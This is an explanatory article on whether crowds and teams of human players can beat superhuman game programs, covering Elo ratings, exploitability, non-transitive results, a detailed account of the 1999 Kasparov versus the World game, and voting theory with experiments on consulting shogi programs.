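# Crowds and teams of human players against superhuman game AI

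## Average strength, exploitable weakness and the ways numbers can help

In chess, Go, shogi and poker, the best programs now beat the best human players. People have tried to beat stronger opponents by joining forces. Some have voted on moves, as thousands did in 1999 against the human champion Garry Kasparov. Others have consulted in small teams, or have played one program repeatedly and shared what worked, as players did when OpenAI opened its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, to the public. Here, a crowd means many people, mostly strangers, who vote on moves in one game or each play the same opponent, while a team is a small group that plays or consults together and can talk freely.

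Some observers think that having more players doesn't help at all here. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay on AI forecasts, claims that the chess program AlphaZero "could defeat all of us combined" with ease, and offers to bet that it would win 100 games before humanity won one. A footnote to the bet rules out a trick that works if the program always answers the same position with the same move. People could then use ninety games to make the program play against itself, adding one new move per game, and end up with forty-five moves for each side at the program's own level. This requires many games and a record of the moves, but no skill at chess.

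### Superhuman programs and self-play

A superhuman game program beats the best human players in normal play; a program that beats only most players is strong. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a finer scale, on which a system is an expert if it outperforms 90 percent of people, a virtuoso if it outperforms 99 percent, and superhuman only if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, is at the top of that scale for Go but is not competent at anything else. A superhuman program can still lose to people. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the word to a program that lost 192 of its 1,069 games against people in an online war game. The program still came first in all ten weekly standings on the game's ladder (a public ranking in which players meet others of similar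 rating) and finished ahead of each of the two strongest humans.

Many of these programs owe their strength to self-play, training in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) lists it among the four methods behind superhuman chess and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero starts with the rules and a neural network full of random numbers. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. A search then tries 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, and produces improved move probabilities, **π**. The program uses these to choose moves for both sides until the game ends in a result *z* of +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce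 (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights. This moves the estimate toward the actual result and the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. The next games use the adjusted network. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none.

AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. Self-play gives a program enormous practice in the positions it tends to bring about, and much less in others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) expect such training to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find. Any that survive are likely to be in positions that a copy of the program would seldom reach.

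### What a rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which one can compute the expected score between two players. The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a rating lead of 100 points, the stronger player has an expected score of 0.64. A lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player's expected score is about 36, 9 and 1 points, respectively.

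After an event, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected score. *Basic Rating Formulae* (Orr, 2012) gives the example of a player rated 2000, with K set at 40, who beats an equal and draws with someone rated 2200. The player's expected score was 0.74 and the actual score was 1.5, so the rating rises by 30.

The formula is less reliable for large rating gaps. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, agrees closely with it at 100 and 400 points but treats any lead above 735 as a certain win. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, refers to an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which real games did not follow the probabilities in FIDE's table. Even a rough estimate is still useful for judging a crowd's results. If 10,000 people who are each 800 rating points weaker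 than a program play it once, the formula predicts that they will score about 99 points in total, even if nobody has found a weakness. A few wins in a very large public event are therefore not evidence of a weakness, but a win that the same person can repeat may be.

A rating summarizes results against a player's usual opponents, so it can't describe the player in isolation. Those opponents may all have overlooked the same weakness.

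### Best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. A player might pick rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, in a population that plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the player gains an average of 1/16 of a point per round, or about 62 points over a thousand rounds, and would look good in any ranking based on those games. But an opponent who always plays paper would beat this player in half of the rounds, lose in a quarter and tie in the rest. That opponent would gain an average of a quarter of a point per round, or 250 points over a thousand rounds, for as long as the player kept the same habit.

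A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent. Against the rock-lover, it is always playing paper. Exploitability is how much a best response wins against a strategy beyond what perfect play would allow it. If *v*\* is the score that perfect play guarantees and *v*(π, b) is what strategy π scores against its best response b, the exploitability of π is *v*\* − *v*(π, b). Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors means choosing at random with equal chances, which guarantees an average score of 0. The rock-lover's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−1/4), or a quarter of a point per round. The random player's exploitability is 0, but that player also averages 0 against the scissors-lovers. Profiting from other people's habits generally requires having habits too, which makes a player exploitable.

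*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured average strength and exploitable weakness in 43 programs that played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. PhasenBott won by an average of 232 points per match but lost by 112 to its toughest opponent in the group. BioPic won by an average of only 196 but lost by 37 at worst. Despite its lower average, BioPic would be the safer choice against an opponent that might specialize in exploiting it.

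Nobody can compute a best response exactly in chess or Go, because there are far too many positions. Exploitability also has a conceptual problem, which Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns every game, because a best response beats both every time. The two differ in how hard the winning line is to find. So Timbers and colleagues trained a second program to look for winning lines against their own versions of AlphaZero and measured how long it took. In Go it always found one, though it needed much longer when its opponent searched more before each move. (Its wins relied on a scoring rule for computer Go; human players would have counted those games as wins for AlphaZero.) In chess it beat an early version but never won a game against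 later ones, probably because it had no initial success to build on. A crowd of people can get stuck in the same way, because an exploit, meaning a repeatable way of beating a particular opponent without having to be the better player overall, is much easier to refine than to find.

### Why results can run in a circle

The players in the rock-paper-scissors example form a circle. The rock-lover (A) beats the scissors-lover (B), B beats the player who always chooses paper (C), and C beats A. Such results are non-transitive, meaning that A does not necessarily beat C just because A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Each player's habit works against one opponent and fails against the other, so none of the three is best overall.

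A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results if and only if, for any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to zero. If each of these odds is three to one, the sum is three times log 3, so no set of ratings fits. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that in such cases the ratings also depend on who plays whom. Suppose A and C each play only B. Odds of three to one correspond to 191 rating points, so A settles 191 points above B and 382 above C, and the Elo formula gives A an expected score of 0.90 against C. When A and C do play each other, A scores only 0.25. If all three pairs had met equally often from the start,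 the three ratings would have been equal.

How much this matters varies from game to game. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites non-transitive results among Go programs and even in human chess, the game for which Elo devised his system. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) nevertheless classes chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive, and the real-time war game StarCraft II as much less so, which is one reason plain self-play has had more trouble there. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game to a top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of circles among players of that skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrows to a point, so style should hardly matter among the very best players, and a weaker player with the right habits should pose little threat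 to a superhuman program. Wang and colleagues, however, found a circle that includes the superhuman Go program KataGo. Human amateurs beat a Go program that the researchers had trained as an attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals.

### Four ways to combine people

The simplest way for a team to use its numbers is to pool judgement on a move, by vote or discussion. This works to the extent that people make different mistakes. One player overlooks a capture, another sees it, and the group plays better than most of its members would alone. But a vote can only choose among moves that somebody has thought of, and if everyone misjudges the position in the same way, adding voters only makes the wrong move more certain to win. Pooling helps by raising the group's average strength, so to beat a superhuman AI this way, the group has to close the rating gap.

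Players who search in parallel for an exploit are trying to win without closing the gap in average strength. Suppose that a player has a one in ten thousand chance of finding a weakness in any game. A single player with time for a hundred games has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If ten thousand people play one game each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. One success is enough, provided that the player can tell the discovery from a fluke. Variety among the searchers also helps. In the experiment by Lanctot and colleagues, programs written independently by different people found, on average, 75 percent of the exploitability that purpose-built learning programs found. That experiment used rock-paper-scissors, where any habit has an obvious answer, so it makes the method look more effective than it would be in Go, where reaching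 a program's weakness may take dozens of odd-looking moves.

Human players can divide the work only in games that have enough of it. In Dota 2, each side has five characters, so five people can each focus on one. The program also controls five characters, so the team has no advantage in numbers. Its members can give each character more attention than one person could, but splitting control hurts them whenever two of them act on different plans. Practicing together should therefore help more than having extra people waiting for a turn.

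Collusion requires at least three players, as in most poker games. Perfect play guarantees a minimum score against any opponent in a two-sided contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, but that guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players. Two people who secretly cooperate can tell each other their cards, or one can make a losing bet that costs the program more than it costs the pair. Neither has to be better at poker than the program, and most rules treat collusion as cheating.

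### What decides how much each is worth

Time per move matters most for pooled judgement. Thousands of people can discuss a move in a day, but not in ten seconds. A slow game gives them an advantage only if the program doesn't also use the extra time. AlphaZero's rating rose with its thinking time, and Timbers and colleagues needed more training to beat a Go program that searched more.

The search for exploits depends mainly on whether the program stays the same while people are playing it. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed opponent in their definition of an attack, and the copying trick against AlphaZero needs one that plays the same move every time it reaches the same position. If the operators retrain or repair the program between sessions, an exploit found in one session may not work in the next, and the crowd would again have to rely on its average strength.

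People also have to know who their opponent is, because an exploit that works against one opponent is often a poor way to play against anybody else. In rock paper scissors, for example, always choosing paper loses badly to someone who favors scissors. A player who meets the program once, under a false name and among dozens of human opponents, has no reason to try the exploit and no way to learn afterwards that it would have worked.

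Finally, the players need a way to share what they find. Without one, each of ten thousand players starts from scratch with the same small chance of success, and anyone who finds a weakness wins a few games without helping the others. With a forum, a chat channel or a collection of recorded games, one discovery can help everyone who is able to carry it out, although the program's operators can usually read the forum too.

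## Kasparov versus the World: how thousands of voters played one strong game

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against everybody who wanted to vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had put more effort into it than into any other game. The World Team (the voters, coaches and analysts who played Black) could still have held a draw on move 54. Because Kasparov was human, the game is only indirect evidence about how a crowd would fare against a superhuman program. But the participants left unusually detailed records of how the crowd played far better than its average member and how it still lost.

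### One move a day

Microsoft ran the game on its MSN Gaming Zone website. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), the site posted Kasparov's latest move and the coaches' advice every second day at 3 p.m. Eastern time. Voting closed at 9 a.m. the next day, and at 3 p.m. Microsoft announced the winning move and the four runners-up. Kasparov then had about twelve hours to reply, and the coaches had another twelve to study his reply before the next vote opened. The move with the most votes won, even without a majority.

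The four teenage coaches were Etienne Bacrot (16) of France, Florin Felecan (19) and Irina Krush (15) of the United States, and Elisabeth Pähtz (14) of Germany. Bacrot was already a grandmaster, the highest title in chess. Each coach recommended a move, usually with reasons, and the grandmaster Danny King wrote a usually neutral running commentary. Microsoft hoped this advice would prevent an early blunder and a repeat of 1996, when Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd.

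More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, but only about 5,000 voted on a typical move. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. That leaves perhaps 250 to 500 people per move who also read the public bulletin board where the World Team discussed the game. Of these, 10 to 20 became regular analysts whom the others respected.

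Many of the votes were poor. On one turn, 2.4 percent of them were for illegal moves, and moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10 percent. Such votes usually did little harm, because people who guess spread their votes over many of the about thirty legal moves in a position, while people who follow a coach concentrate theirs on two or three. A sensible move can therefore win with 40 percent of the vote even if a large part of the crowd is guessing. But a plausible mistake can win the same way if a coach supports it.

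### The queen move that surprised Kasparov

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row, and they put three dots before a move by Black. 10...Qe6 means that Black moved the queen to e6 on the tenth move. Black usually castled here, which brings the king to safety, but White had then kept a small, lasting advantage in many recent games.

The black queen on e6 attacks two white pawns in the centre, and White has no comfortable way to protect both. But the move also lets a white knight jump forward and attack Black's king and a rook together. Kasparov took this chance, and by move 14 he had won the rook, while Black had taken both pawns and the knight. In the usual count a pawn is worth one point, a knight three and a rook five, so each side had lost five points. Kasparov had no pawns left in the centre, and Black had more pieces in useful places, but Black's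 king was stuck in the middle of the board, unable to castle. Neither side could rely on earlier games for guidance.

No recorded game contained the move. Krush had found it while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set and studied it for over a week. She showed it to her trainers, introduced it on the bulletin board, and wrote to Pähtz, who recommended it too. Two Russian grandmasters, Alexander Khalifman and Konstantin Sakaev, endorsed it. The move won with 53 percent of the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

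One coach, not the crowd, invented the World Team's most famous move. A few experts checked it, and the voters trusted them. Afterwards Microsoft asked the coaches not to coordinate their advice, presumably to get a wider range of suggestions, so anyone who wanted to combine the team's ideas had to do it somewhere else.

### Krush's analysis tree

Thousands of voters played one strong game largely through Krush's work. Bacrot and Felecan had higher ratings, but Krush read the bulletin board. She writes in *Kasparov Versus the World – An Analysis* that, as far as she could tell, no other coach did so regularly. She collected what people posted there, added analysis from her trainers and from grandmasters who wrote to her, and published the result as an analysis tree.

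An analysis tree starts from the current position. Each plausible move is a branch, each reply branches from that move, and the analysts extend the branches until they reach positions they can judge. They then work backwards from those judgements to assess the earlier moves. If every known reply to a move leads to a draw, the move looks safe, but if somebody finds a single reply that wins for White, they rule it out. An amateur with no view of the game as a whole can therefore make a decisive contribution by finding one good reply deep inside one branch.

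The tree saved people from analysing lines that somebody had already refuted. It also gave voters a reason to prefer Krush's move, because she could show the analysis behind it. As her influence grew, stronger players began to send her their ideas. On move 18, Khalifman, who belonged to a group of Russian grandmasters called the GM School, suggested a quiet pawn move. Krush recommended it, while the other three coaches recommended a knight move. The pawn move won by 43 percent to 35.

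The World Team played the move that Krush recommended on every turn from the tenth to the fiftieth, though some of the votes were very close. On move 26, the other three coaches again disagreed with her, and her move won by 42.61 percent to 42.14, a margin of about 24 votes among 5,000 voters.

Move 36 shows how much could depend on such a margin, and how many people could contribute to one decision. Felecan had suggested that Kasparov might move his king toward the corner. Ken Regan, a strong player who had become one of the leading analysts, developed this into a slightly different king move and found that the natural defence to it would lose. He sent a short demonstration to one of Krush's trainers. Kasparov played that king move a day later, which astonished most of the bulletin board, and Krush and her helpers worked through the night from Regan's message. She recommended moving Black's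 king to the centre. Bacrot and Felecan recommended the natural pawn move that Regan had shown to lose, and Pähtz recommended a knight move that also lost according to Krush's analysis. Krush's king move won the vote by 37.69 percent to 37.11, or about 29 votes in 5,000.

Most voters on that turn wanted other moves. The World Team survived partly because the mistaken voters split their votes among different moves, and partly because one coach had seen an email that the others had not.

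The arrangement was hard on Krush. From about move 10, some people on the bulletin board insulted her and accused her of stealing ideas. Around move 35 she stopped reading it. After a few days, other team members persuaded her with a petition to return, but she now ignored anonymous posts and some named posters. She was reading posts by about 20 people by move 40, and by fewer than a dozen by move 50, when she was back at school and playing in tournaments.

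### From a draw to a loss

After fifty moves, each side had turned a pawn into a new queen. Besides the kings and queens, only one white pawn and two black pawns remained. Kasparov wanted to advance his pawn three more squares and get another queen. The World Team had to keep checking his king, or advance its own pawns quickly enough to force him to deal with them. The chess programs of 1999 helped little, because the consequences of a move could take dozens of moves to appear.

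On move 51, Krush and most of the serious analysts wanted to put the king in the corner (51...Ka1). Pähtz suggested advancing a pawn (51...b5), Felecan suggested another pawn move, and Bacrot gave no advice that day. 51...b5 won the vote by 39 percent to 34, the first time in forty moves that the voters had rejected Krush's recommendation. Somebody calling himself Jose Unodos then wrote on the bulletin board that he had stuffed the ballot box, and described how, but Microsoft replied that this was impossible.

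Two moves later, Martin Sims, a New Zealander, tried the method by voting repeatedly for 53...Qe2, which gives away the queen. The move finished among the top five with nearly 5 percent of the vote. If about 5,000 people voted, he cast some 250 votes. Krush, Regan and Hodges point out in *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame* that this share was larger than the margin on move 51, though the rounded totals make the two about equal. Sims had shown that one person could have decided the vote on move 51. It is still unknown whether anyone did, and Microsoft later maintained that only the vote on move 59 was significantly affected by stuffing.

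Fraud isn't needed to explain why the vote on move 52 went wrong. In about 36 hours, several analysts on the bulletin board had built a convincing case for 52...Kc1, and Krush recommended it. But two other coaches preferred 52...Kb2, and King, the supposedly neutral moderator, argued against 52...Kc1 using analysis that Krush considered weak. The GM School's website also still recommended 52...Kb2 because nobody there had updated it. 52...Kb2 won with 42 percent of the vote. The World Team had found a good move but failed to persuade enough of its thousands of voters to choose it.

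On move 54 the analysts themselves made a mistake. Kasparov could make a dangerous queen move to either f2 or f4, and the World Team had worried mostly about f2. The reply 54...Qd5 loses quickly against Qf2 but holds against Qf4, which Kasparov chose. In *Move 54*, Krush, Regan and Hodges admit that the team never checked this reply to Qf4 in depth. They compare the error to what the chess psychologist Nikolaus Krogius called a retained image, in which a player keeps seeing an earlier position after the pieces have moved.

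Krush felt that neither 54...Qd5 nor 54...Qd3 gave Black more than a 30 percent chance. She recommended giving up a pawn with 54...b4 so that the black queen could start checking, and the voters followed her. The sacrifice had worked in the team's analysis of 52...Kc1, but it no longer worked because the black king now stood in the corner, where White's queen could attack it more easily.

On move 58, an email problem kept Kasparov's move from reaching Krush at the usual time, and she went to bed because she had school tests the next morning. She sent her recommendation, 58...Qf5, after she got home, too late for Microsoft's staff to post it. Felecan had recommended the same move, but Bacrot and Pähtz recommended 58...Qe4, which players on the bulletin board had already worked out would lose quickly. 58...Qe4 won the vote by 49 percent to 44.

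Many people were furious. On the next move, a large majority voted to give away the queen in protest, some of them more than once. Microsoft cancelled the result because of ballot stuffing, after insisting for weeks that ballot stuffing could not affect the game. It then added an option to resign, and on October 22, when Kasparov announced a forced checkmate, 51 percent of voters chose to resign.

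### Which move lost

The assessment of the endgame changed several times. An endgame tablebase gives the result of perfect play for every position with a certain set of pieces. In 1999 general tablebases covered positions with at most five pieces, and this endgame had seven. Soon after the game Peter Karrer, a Swiss member of the World Team, computed special tables for the positions with six pieces. These proved that Kasparov was winning once he had taken the pawn offered on move 54.

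For the moves before that, the analysts still had to rely on their own work. They first concluded that 52...Kb2 had been a losing mistake, that Kasparov had then given up the win with an inaccurate queen move, and that on move 54 only 54...Qd5 would have saved the game. Then Helio Cardoso found a queen check that everyone had overlooked. In an update to *Kasparov Versus the World*, Regan therefore withdrew the claim that 54...Qd3 lost and said he now believed it was a draw. He still thought that Kasparov could have won with a different queen move on move 53, which would have made 52...Kb2 the decisive error after all. The complete seven-piece tables that became available in 2012 contradict this claim.

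| Move | Krush's recommendation | World Team's move | Result with perfect play from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Ka1 | b5 | Draw |
| 52 | Kc1 | Kb2 | Draw |
| 54 | b4 | b4 | Kasparov wins |
| 58 | Qf5 (not posted in time) | Qe4 | Kasparov wins, as he would after Qf5 |

According to the tablebases, the World lost the game on move 54 with a move that Krush herself had recommended. The two votes she lost on moves 51 and 52 made the defence harder but did not lose the game. Many on the World Team thought at the time that a careless crowd had let down good analysts, but the tablebases don't support this. Bacrot's 54...Qd5 and the 54...Qd3 of Felecan and Pähtz would both have drawn, although Bacrot had offered no analysis that might have persuaded voters. Always playing the move that the most coaches recommended would not have been safe either, because it would have saved the game on move 54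 but chosen the losing pawn move on move 36.

The late email also matters less in theory than it seemed to, since 58...Qf5 loses too, but it might have mattered a good deal in practice. According to Marko and Haworth, the forced checkmate after 54...b4 was 83 moves away. A lookup in St-Jean's forum thread, *Kasparov vs The World*, gives mate in 79 after 58...Qf5. Kasparov published an analysis to prove that he would have won against that move, but Krush and colleagues found a mistake in it that would have let Black draw. With a day or two for each move, Kasparov might have corrected himself during the game, but the World Team's chances were better than the theoretical result suggests.

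Kasparov had also missed opportunities. On move 38 he considered a rook move that later analysis found would have beaten the World Team's prepared defence. The World Team missed a draw on move 54, but it had that chance partly because Kasparov had not played the rook move.

### Why the game is a poor measure of crowds

Krush's rating was roughly 300 to 400 points below Kasparov's, so by the Elo formula she could expect to score between 9 and 15 percent against him in ordinary play. The World Team held a draw for 53 moves, clearly better than Krush alone could be expected to do at a tournament, although this game was not played under tournament conditions.

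With a day for each move, a weaker player can look up openings, try moves on a board instead of mentally, and check every idea several times. Much of Kasparov's usual superiority came from better preparation and faster, more accurate calculation, which matter less at that pace. A single player in Krush's position would also have benefited from the slow schedule. Nobody knows how much of the World Team's improvement came from its size and how much came from the extra time.

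Kasparov and the World Team's 50,000 players both had help from experts and computers. Kasparov consulted Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman and used the chess program Deep Junior. The World Team had its own computer group, and at least half a dozen grandmasters took an interest, including Khalifman, who won FIDE's world championship during the game.

Reading the World Team's bulletin board gave Kasparov a strong advantage. The team could coordinate thousands of people only by publishing its analysis, so he could see which replies his opponents feared and which they had overlooked. Organizers of later games of this kind used password-protected forums or asked the opponent to promise not to look.

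Finally, the match was only one game. Even a player as good as Kasparov would lose some games to him, especially with Black, who moves second. Another crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, in 2025. One loss and one draw are too few results to estimate a crowd's rating to within hundreds of points.

### Three lessons people have drawn

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about collaboration, regards the game as convincing evidence that a large group can solve creative problems far beyond any of its members. He considers the World Team arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best, and credits this to Krush bringing everyone's best ideas into one place. The history of move 36 fits his view. Felecan, Regan, Krush and her trainers each supplied a piece of the answer. Felecan supplied the first piece, but recommended the losing move when he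 had to decide alone. On move 19, bulletin board users found a flaw in the analysis of the GM School, whose members were much stronger players than most of the people checking their work.

The claim about history's strongest players is harder to accept. It compares a team that had computers and a day for each move with individuals who had minutes per move and no books or computers. A fair comparison would be with a few grandmasters working together under the same conditions as the team, but nobody ran that experiment.

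Sceptics think that Kasparov more or less faced a few grandmasters, and that the other 50,000 people followed these experts and made the event look bigger than it was. Kasparov hinted during the game that his real opponent was the GM School, and later that it was SmartChess, the company that managed Krush. One voter recalled that by about move 18 he had stopped reading the other coaches, since it was obvious whose move would win the vote. Marko and Haworth's figures also support this view. If nine voters in ten saw only the coaches' moves, those voters can't have contributed any analysis.

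This seems right about the voters, but "a few experts" is too narrow, because the people who did the analysis included amateurs known only by their aliases, whom the organizers could not have picked in advance. Carter Mobley, who posted as "Alekhine via Ouija", supplied much of the case for 52...Kc1. Opening the game to everyone was a way of finding such people. A crowd of 50,000 that yields 20 good analysts is useful even if the rest only vote, provided their votes don't undo the analysts' work.

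Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has used the result as evidence that minds add up poorly, which is nearly the opposite of Nielsen's view. Tens of thousands of people, helped by grandmasters and computers, could not outplay one man. If human intelligence simply accumulated, they should have beaten him easily.

This is a sound argument against simple addition. The World Team was nowhere near thousands of times as good as one of its coaches, and it probably would not have become much better with another 50,000 voters. But if the sceptics are right about who did the work, the game tested perhaps two or three dozen minds rather than 50,000, and they came within one move of a draw against the best player alive while he read their notes. The team also had enough people to find a draw on move 54. Bacrot had already published the saving move, and many World Team members preferred 54...Qd3, which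 would also have held. The team lost because it had come to depend on the judgement of one fifteen-year-old, who by then had time to read fewer than a dozen of the others.

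## What voting and consultation add to the quality of a move

In 1999 most of the World Team's voters chose between a few moves that coaches had recommended. How much such a vote can improve the move depends on how often each voter is right and whether voters make the same mistakes. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result on this question in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

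Suppose each member of a group independently chooses between two options and picks the better one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority does worse than a single member, and gets worse as more voters join.

With eleven voters, at least six have to be right for the majority to be right. The chance of that is the sum of C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11, where p is each voter's chance of being right and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of eleven. The majority is right about 75 percent of the time if each voter is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 25 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

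A vote helps with moves that most players judge well and hurts with moves that most misjudge, so it can make a group worse than its average member. For example, if each player is right 90 percent of the time in two thirds of positions and 30 percent of the time in the rest, each is right 70 percent of the time overall. A large crowd of these players would get nearly all of the easier positions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, for a total of about 67 percent.

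Former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of almost 69,000 people on the website Chess.com in 2024, in a game that gave the crowd a harder position. On move 14 the crowd took a pawn with its queen, which also defended one of its own pawns and attacked another of Anand's. In *End of The World*, grandmaster Luke McShane (2024) calls this choice superficial, because it let Anand's queen join a crushing attack on the crowd's king. Two less obvious moves were stronger. Anand gave checkmate ten moves later.

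Making a very large crowd larger barely improves its choice of moves. If 16,000 people vote independently between two moves and each has a 51 percent chance of choosing the better one, the majority is right more than 99 percent of the time, but if each has a 49 percent chance, it is wrong just as often.

### Thirty moves instead of two

In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe cite Christian List and Robert Goodin's extension of the theorem to choices among more than two moves. The move with the most votes is more likely to be right than a single voter's choice if each voter is more likely to pick the best move than any other particular move. The voters can be wrong most of the time, as long as their errors don't concentrate on one move.

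The guessers did little harm in 1999 because their votes were spread across many moves. Suppose that 10,000 people vote and 9,000 of them choose at random among thirty moves. Each move gets about 300 random votes, and luck typically shifts the difference between two moves by only about 25. If 600 of the other voters choose the best move and 400 choose the second best, the best move wins by about 900 votes to 700. Random errors spread even more thinly in games with more legal moves. In *The power of teams that disagree*, Marcolino, Xu and colleagues (2015) proved that, in their model of voting, a diverse team improves as the number of possible moves grows.

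But a small part of the crowd can outvote everyone who understands the position if its members make the same mistake. Suppose one guesser in ten falls for the same tempting capture. The capture then gets 900 votes from them and 270 from the remaining guessers, and beats the best move by 1,170 to 870.

Voting also helps less when voters tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is *r*, then *n* voters provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.1, the equivalent number of independent voters never exceeds ten, however many people vote. A crowd whose members are each right 60 percent of the time would then be right roughly three quarters of the time, about as often as the eleven independent voters above. Chess players learn from the same books and often the same coaches, so their errors will inevitably be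 somewhat correlated.

Good moves can suffer from split votes too. Walter Polhill (1996), in *CHESS*, a humorous newspaper column, suggests that this happened when Anatoly Karpov played an internet crowd in 1996. There were two strong options on move 5, and Polhill guesses that the better players divided their votes between them, so the dull knight move favoured by weaker players won. If 60 percent of voters split evenly between two good moves, a bad move can win with 40 percent. Polhill also complains that a bishop move on turn 12 fitted neither of the two sensible plans. A crowd that votes separately on every move can start one plan and continue with another, even if either plan would have been good on its own.

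### How small errors add up

If a player has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a serious mistake on each move, the chance of getting through forty moves without one is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. At 98 percent per move it falls to 45 percent, and at 95 percent to 13 percent. (This treats the moves as independent, although in real games mistakes cluster in difficult positions.) A vote that halves a 2 percent error rate prevents a serious mistake on an average of one move in a hundred, but it raises the chance of playing forty moves without one from 45 to 67 percent.

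Avoiding mistakes matters more against a stronger opponent. Kasparov's mistakes in 1999 gave the World Team chances to recover from its own. A crowd gets far fewer such chances against a superhuman program, so it will usually lose if it plays 39 good moves and one bad one.

### When talking works better than voting

In consultation, players discuss a move before anybody commits to it. Five Go professionals did this when they played AlphaGo as a team in 2017. Suppose a natural-looking move loses to a hidden reply, and each of five players has a 10 percent chance of seeing that reply. A majority will see it less than 1 percent of the time, so a vote almost always goes wrong. But the chance that at least one player sees it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If that player can show the others, the team avoids the mistake.

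Consultation works because a winning reply is much easier to check than to find. Krush's analysis tree in 1999 also relied on this. Consultation helps less when nobody can demonstrate the answer, such as when players must decide whether active pieces are worth a weakened pawn. A confident speaker may then persuade everyone without being right, and a vote held afterwards counts that person's opinion many times. Independent votes are more useful in such positions because they average out individual errors.

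Both kinds of position came up when Magnus Carlsen faced a crowd on Chess.com in 2025. Dane Mattson (Fischwitsch), one of the crowd's five coaches, described the voting in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*. On move 5, a bishop move that would have let Carlsen win a piece led the early voting. Coaches and members pointed this out, and the crowd switched to a knight exchange. Chess.com's reporter TarjeiJS wrote in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the losing move still got 35 percent of the vote and fell only 700 votes short.

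The other dispute was about whether to push a pawn to c5, which would attack Carlsen's queen but leave a lasting weakness behind. The coaches warned against the push for several moves, and their side won the vote on move 8 by just over 600 votes. On move 12, after more analysis and many memes, the crowd played it anyway. Mattson called the choice tragic. Carlsen was pleased at first, but then found he had overlooked a follow-up that equalized the game. So discussion prevented the mistake that somebody could prove, but the voters may have been right to ignore their coaches about the c5 push, which was a question of judgement.

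### What experiments with programs have measured

Researchers can have programs play a thousand games under different voting rules, which they can't do with a human crowd. *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2011) reports that three well-known programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, played better when they voted on each move than any of them did alone.

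Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues measured the gain from voting with four programs in *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*. Three of the programs each played 1,000 games against the fourth, Gekisashi, at four seconds a move. Bonanza, the best of the four, won 62 percent, and the other two won 36 and 37 percent. Gekisashi would score 50 percent against itself. All four voting together won 73 percent against Gekisashi. By the Elo formula, 62 percent is a lead of 85 rating points and 73 percent is a lead of 173. Voting therefore gained about 88 points over the best member, with a sampling error of about 33 points, and about 200 points over the average member.

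This is a large gain for such a simple method, but it is small compared with the gap between people and superhuman programs. For a player rated 800 points below a program, gaining 88 points would raise the expected score from about 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

Hoki and colleagues also tried dividing the analysis among several computers. Eight machines running the program GPS Shogi, each examining different continuations, won more than 70 percent of games against a single machine, a gain of at least 147 points. This gain isn't strictly comparable with the one from voting because the test conditions differed, but together they suggest that a group with enough time should divide up the analysis as well as vote on the result.

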